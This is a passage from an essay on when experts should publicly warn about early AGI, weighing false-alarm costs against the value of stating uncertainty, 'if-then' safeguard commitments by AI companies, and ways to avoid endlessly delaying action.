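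In this example, speaking is worthwhile only if a false alarm would reduce later attention by less than about 5.6 points. If the chance of early AGI is one in three, the limit rises to 25 points. The numbers are invented, and the calculation leaves out any lasting benefit from an early response. Still, it shows why somebody who thought AGI was very unlikely to come soon could reasonably worry about false alarms in 2017, and why somebody who agrees with Christiano now has much less reason to worry about them.

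Speakers can lose less of their audience's later attention by stating their uncertainty. Someone who says "about 10%" is not proved wrong if nothing happens. If such a warning reduces later attention by only 2 points, it is worth giving when governments would heed it more than 18% of the time, even though they would heed a confident warning 50% of the time.

Some evidence suggests that expressing uncertainty protects speakers. The late-2025 critic largely spared Geoffrey Hinton, who had repeated a low-confidence forecast of 5 to 20 years in 2023, 2024 and 2025. His date had slipped by two years if taken literally, but the critic thought that might be too literal a reading. This fits the British vaccine experiment, in which sounding certain reduced trust in the government.

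However, listeners may miss the uncertainty in a forecast. The person who worried in 2023 about crying wolf noticed that colleagues outside the field often came away thinking AGI was near, even though some experts had qualified their forecasts. A range of 5 to 20 years is also difficult to check. Speakers can make such a forecast more useful by giving a probability for a particular date and saying what evidence would change that probability.

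How long to wait also depends on what the speaker is asking for. In the replies to *How I hope the EA community will respond to the AI bubble popping*, one reader argued that even a 10% chance of transformative AI within the decade justified the community's work. Others answered that some measures would do harm if AGI was not near, because stopping useful AI could slow economic growth and medical research. That is a reason to want strong evidence before a long ban, but a much weaker reason to delay reporting rules or emergency plans, which a government can drop if they prove unnecessary. Another reason for patience comes from the debate between Kokotajlo and Erdil, in a line Patel used as its subtitle: "If we pause now, people still won't understand what's at stake." But people are unlikely to understand sooner if experts keep quiet in the meantime.

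Waiting is also easy to prolong. In MIRI's early days, Yudkowsky noticed that people who planned to donate "next year" often still planned to donate "next year" a year later. An expert who wants to wait can avoid this by writing down what evidence would be enough for them to act and what they will then do. AI companies have begun making similar "if-then" commitments to adopt particular safeguards if their models have dangerous abilities. These can work as small fire alarms if the companies' tests detect those abilities.

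Yudkowsky also suggested a way to tell whether more evidence would help. Someone might think there is a 50% chance of AGI within a certain number of years but feel too uncertain to act. If they would act without hesitation once everybody else gave the same odds and agreed on what to do, they already have enough evidence, and the fear of going first is holding them back.
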